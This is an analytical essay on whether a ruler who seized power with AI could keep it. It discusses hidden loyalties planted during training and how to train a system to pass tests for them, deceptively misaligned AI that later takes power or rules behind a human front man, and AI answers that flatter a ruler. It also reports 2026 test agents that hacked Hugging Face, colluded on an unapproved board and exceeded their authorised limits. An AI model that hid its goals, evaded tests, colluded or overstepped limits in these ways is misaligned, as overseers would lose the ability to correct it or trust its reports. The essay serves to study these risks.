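Surveillance may still reduce a ruler's dependence on his army. Political Violence at Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) argues that digital technology matters most for preventive repression, which stops opponents from organising. A ruler who prevents a mass protest does not have to rely on soldiers to fire on it. He may also save money on buying support. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites Xu Xu's finding that more surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which makes it cheaper for a dictator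 to win over everyone else.

Protests may also account for more of the danger than they once did. Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 percent. These figures count regimes, so they omit coups that replaced a leader but left his regime in place. If removals of leaders have shifted in the same direction, preventing removal by the military would protect a ruler today less than the 501 historical cases imply.

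Much less is known about how digital tools work against insiders. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (2025), Yoo and Moon argue that research on digital repression concentrates on the general population and often overlooks elites, although insiders remove most authoritarian leaders. According to research cited by Frantz and colleagues, China's government leaves many online complaints about local corruption uncensored, which helps it monitor its officials. But catching a corrupt county official is much easier than finding out what a few generals say to one another in private.

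Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for using it legally. They thought these systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. A ruler at that time still needed obedient soldiers.

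## How could a ruler who relied on AI still lose power?

Suppose a ruler has got past that stage, and AI systems fight for him, run his ministries and watch his generals. He now needs far fewer people, but he still needs someone to maintain the systems, and the systems have to do what he wants. Other states may have AI that is just as good, and he will also grow old.

### The people who maintain the systems

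The technicians who would become the ruler's new insiders do different jobs. Some train the AI systems and shape their goals. Others test the systems, install updates, or hold the cryptographic keys that authorise changes to them.

Davidson says on AXRP that the staff who run the last stages of training are probably best placed to plant a hidden loyalty, because those stages shape a system's personality and goals. It would help them to conspire with the staff who test for hidden goals, but if they could get the testers' code, they could train the system to pass the tests without the testers' help. Davidson therefore favours keeping such teams apart, and a ruler could do the same to protect himself.

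He could also require several people to approve each change. Suppose five engineers each hold a key, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of turning against him.

| Keys needed for a change | Chance that disloyal engineers can make a change | Chance that disloyal engineers can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

If one key is enough to update the army's code, a single traitor can turn the army against the ruler, and if all five are needed, a single traitor can stop him from repairing a fault during a rebellion. Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise only because the example treats the engineers' loyalties as independent. They may all turn at once if they learn that he plans to dismiss them. He could keep every key himself, but unless he understood the code, he would still rely on an engineer to tell him what each update did.

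Software engineers have not yet overthrown a ruler, so the closest precedents involve private suppliers of force. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. He suggests this is because the manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and because several manufacturers would have to work together. Neither obstacle would protect a ruler whose weapons operated themselves and came from one developer. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, brings up Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries had fought for Russia in Ukraine before they marched towards Moscow in June 2023, then gave up. The revolt shows the danger of depending on an outside supplier of force, but because Prigozhin commanded human fighters, it doesn't show how easily a supplier could turn machines against their owner.

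If AI developed the next systems, this danger might disappear, because few engineers would be left to bribe or fear. Davidson and colleagues think only senior leaders might still have access to the best systems.

But the ruler's AI would keep any changes the engineers had made before they left. In the same report, Davidson and colleagues describe how a system with a hidden loyalty can build that loyalty into the systems it designs, which pass it on in turn. They worry about a company head using this method to take power, but an engineer could also use it against the company head. The engineer would risk exposure for years, because a new test could reveal the loyalty if anyone had kept a copy of the system.

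Davidson expects a future military to contain hundreds of different AI systems that control many kinds of equipment, and he thinks one party might find it very hard to keep control of them all. A ruler could make this easier by using the same software everywhere, but an attacker might then get into most of his weapons through a single flaw. Davidson and colleagues see this danger in any military whose AI comes from one developer.

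A ruler who had automated all this work would need AI to tell him whether his other AI was still obedient.

### Systems that do not obey

Some systems might disobey a usurper because their developers had trained them to. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups. A ruler who captured such systems would have to retrain them, which would require skilled people or other AI. If the retraining was incomplete, he might not find out until he ordered them to fire on a crowd.

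A more serious possibility is that the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. A deceptively misaligned system behaves well while people can still correct it, then pursues its own goals once they cannot.

A leader who seizes power with AI could make it much easier for the AI systems to take power themselves. He has to give them weapons, access to networks and authority over officials. He also has to remove the people who might stop him, such as independent auditors, officers and courts. These are largely the same people who might notice the systems misbehaving, and because most of the population opposes him, he can't easily recruit others to monitor them. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the systems took power from its leader.

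The risk of being betrayed by his own AI might deter a plotter who understood it. Filan argues on AXRP that a company head who made an AI system secretly loyal to him would have shown that AI can hide its goals, so he should wonder whether it was deceiving him too. Even if he were 95 percent sure of its loyalty, he would be accepting a 5 percent chance of disaster when he already had a comfortable life.

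Davidson doubts that fear of misalignment would deter a plotter. The company could have better tests than outside auditors, and a system trained to pass the auditors' tests might fail ones it had never seen. He also expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its makers unaided, because a large research effort can teach a system much more than it could work out alone. And a company that already thought its AI safe enough to sell would see little added risk in making it loyal to the company's head. But he grants that a plotter would probably have to put the systems into the army sooner and more widely than would otherwise happen, so a real fear of misalignment could hold the plotter back.

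A leader who is still in charge after a coup carried out by his AI systems has some reason to think they are not misaligned, because they were able to seize the country and handed it to him. The strength of that reason depends on whether misaligned systems would have taken power for themselves immediately. Suppose he had thought there was a 20 percent chance that his systems were misaligned. If half of all misaligned systems would have taken power immediately, the chance is now 11 percent (10 of the remaining 90 cases). If all of them would wait for a better moment, it is still 20 percent.

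AI systems might wait to remove a human ruler because he was useful to them, for instance in dealing with foreign governments. He could then lose power without noticing. Archigos's coders could not record that machines ran the country behind a human front man, because they define an effective leader as a person.

A ruler who gave weapons to AI systems like those tested in 2026 could not have counted on them to stay within his orders. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.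 In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Neither case involved an attempt to take over a government.

### Whether AI tells the ruler the truth

Even obedient AI systems could endanger a ruler by giving him a false picture of his country. Dictators already have this problem, because people are afraid to give them bad news or say what they think. A ruler who doesn't know that a province is close to revolt, or that his army is short of ammunition, can make mistakes that ruin an otherwise secure position.

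AI might give a ruler more accurate reports, because software has no career to protect and can compare a governor's claims with satellite images, tax payments and private messages. A ruler who once relied on reports passed up through ten officials could check the local facts himself.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can mislead a dictator. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and in a dictatorship fear and propaganda distort the data. Democracies have critics, journalists and elections that can expose an algorithm's mistakes, but a dictatorship has silenced many of the people who would point them out. The ruler then acts on the mistake, and the results may seem to confirm it.

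Suppose two provinces are equally discontented, but old records wrongly suggest that most of the trouble is in the north. An AI system sends 70 of the ruler's 100 informers there and 30 to the south. If every ten informers uncover one plot, they find seven in the north and three in the south. The new data seem to show that the system was right, and the ruler misses most of what is happening in the south.

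There is some evidence that censorship changes what AI learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two versions of the software associated different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom, and with Chinese historical figures and events. But the study concerns public text, and a ruler's own systems could use secret police files and uncensored messages.

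Access to private data would solve only part of the problem. People who know that machines read their messages will be careful in private too, so messages may become less honest as surveillance improves. Sensors can still count tanks or measure harvests, but they cannot easily reveal what a general would do in a crisis. AI is therefore likely to be more useful to a ruler for checking physical facts than for judging who is loyal.

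The ruler could also spoil the reports himself. Developers often train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If a ruler's advisers retrained or replaced every system that annoyed him, he would end up with systems whose answers flattered him, as those of frightened ministers do. He could avoid this by rewarding accurate forecasts even when he disliked them, but he would have to accept that he was sometimes wrong and keep his officials from changing the accuracy scores.

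Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is strongest for AI that learns from records the regime has distorted. A much more capable system might detect the distortions and correct for them, but the ruler might not believe the corrections.

### Rivals with comparable AI

Goemans and colleagues report that foreign states deposed 72 of the leaders in the 2009 version of Archigos, or 2.4 percent of all spells in office. Of these leaders, 39 went into exile, 16 went to prison, one was killed and 16 escaped punishment. The share is small partly because invasions are costly and partly because domestic enemies removed many leaders first.

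A ruler who had used AI to deal with his domestic enemies would have more to fear from foreign states with similar technology. How much more would depend on how large his lead was and how long it lasted. The table shows the ratio of the work a leader's AI could do to the work a rival's could do, assuming for simplicity that both amounts double at a steady rate.

| Rival's delay | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every month |
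|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

A year's delay would hardly matter at the slowest rate of AI progress but could be decisive at the fastest. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to speed up once AI does most AI research, so that even a few months could create an enormous gap between developers. They also think that rising costs will leave fewer developers able to compete, and that a government that merged its country's projects into one could gain a lead of many years. The leading developer could extend its lead by buying up computer chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them. A ruler could do this more easily than a company, since he could confiscate his domestic competitors' computers.

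A ruler's lead in software has to last long enough for him to turn it into physical strength, such as robots and air defences. If that takes two years and his rivals catch up in one, he gets little lasting protection. Rivals could also shorten his lead by stealing his systems. Seizing power might itself slow his progress if engineers fled or foreign suppliers stopped selling to him. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a ruler elsewhere could lose access to them quickly.

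Other governments would also have a reason to act before a usurper became too strong. In Sudduth's model of purges, officers strike early if they expect to grow weaker, and a state that saw a usurper becoming more powerful than it was would face a similar choice. It might decide against war, especially if he had nuclear weapons, and would then be more likely to hack his systems or help his domestic opponents.

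Domestic rivals might have their own AI. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson agrees that a company would find a coup much harder if another company's systems controlled half the army. The same division would endanger a ruler after he took power, because whoever controlled the other half could use it against him. He could rely on a single supplier, but that would give its engineers more power and make any flaw in its software more dangerous.

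A ruler whose country had no leading AI developer would have to buy his systems abroad. He would depend on foreigners for updates and could not be sure they had not built in hidden functions. Davidson and Filan discuss whether developers could refuse to sell to countries where a coup seemed likely, or sell them only systems with built-in limits. Davidson worries that refusing would only delay the problem, because China would eventually sell its own systems to autocracies. Competition between suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to bring the ruler down by cutting him off, but a supplier could still tamper with what it sold.

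### Age, death and the choice of an heir

A ruler who survived all this would still eventually die. In the 2009 version of Archigos, 184 of the 3,025 spells in office, or 6 percent, ended in natural death, and another 60, or 2 percent, ended in retirement through ill health. These shares are small because most leaders lose office some other way first.

Natural death would matter more to a ruler who had blocked the other ways of losing power. The next table shows outcomes for 100 hypothetical rulers who seize power at age 50 and never leave voluntarily. Their risk of natural death starts at 0.5 percent a year and doubles every eight years, roughly as in rich countries. Their yearly risk of forced removal is either 9.5 percent, the earlier rough estimate for past usurpers, or 1.6 percent, the earlier rough estimate if AI stopped every removal by soldiers, officials, protesters and rebels.

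| Yearly risk of forced removal | Forced out by age 90 | Died in office by age 90 | Still ruling at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 88 | 11 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.6% | 35 | 56 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 83 | 17 |

With the lower risk of removal, most of these rulers would die in office, unlike most usurpers, but their regimes would still need someone or something to take over.

An ageing ruler has good reason not to name an heir, since the heir would gain from his death. AI could make an heir more dangerous. Heirs have traditionally needed the support of generals and ministers to take over, and could not be sure of getting it. If the ruler's machines were programmed to obey the heir as soon as the ruler died, the heir would have much less to fear from killing him.

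The ruler could keep the heir's name secret, even from the heir, or instruct the systems to reject anyone who had caused his death. The systems would then have to investigate his death and decide who should rule. If he had a stroke or became confused, they would have to decide whether he was still fit to rule, and whoever could convince them that he wasn't could take his place. If he left no instructions, the people with access to the systems would probably fight for control of them.

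### Could AI carry the regime past its founder?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, treats succession as the main obstacle to permanent dictatorship. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live more normally and began moving towards a market economy.

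Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. But while freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their commitment. He therefore concludes that the great dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would leave no outside rivals.

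AI could make a committed human successor unnecessary. A regime's founder could leave instructions to AI systems that would neither age nor stop following them. Those systems could govern directly or remove any successor who departed from his wishes.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They use "lock-in" to mean that some set of values or goals comes to control a society for an extremely long time. They argue that advanced AI could store complicated goals digitally, for instance in systems that judge new situations as the founders would have. It could also keep many copies of these goals in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed.

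Adding a few copies can make failure much less likely. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption each year, that failures are independent, and that the majority version replaces any damaged copy every year. The chance that a majority fail in the same year is about three in a million with three copies and about one in a hundred million with five. Over a million years, three copies would almost certainly fail, while five would have only about a 1 percent chance of failing.

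Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions built on such systems could remain stable for millions of years unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent disrupted them. Their report provided the in-depth technical support that an earlier Cold Takes essay, *Weak point in “most important century”*, had acknowledged was missing. That essay had called its own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

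AI systems that preserve a ruler's goal could still reach different conclusions about what it requires. For example, a founder might order his systems to protect the nation, then die before anyone asks whether that includes citizens who have moved to another planet. The regime could try to prevent this by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values, but this could also hold back science and leave it weaker than its rivals. Error correction that keeps the systems' goals from changing would also preserve the founder's mistakes, including any hidden fault in those goals.

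The exception for intelligent opponents is also large. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest conclusion assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. A usurper who controlled one country among many would not meet that condition, and he might lose a war even if his AI systems preserved his wishes perfectly.

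According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he said the question requires guesswork. The estimate covers every way such a government might arise, so it is not the chance that a ruler who seizes one country with AI would achieve this.
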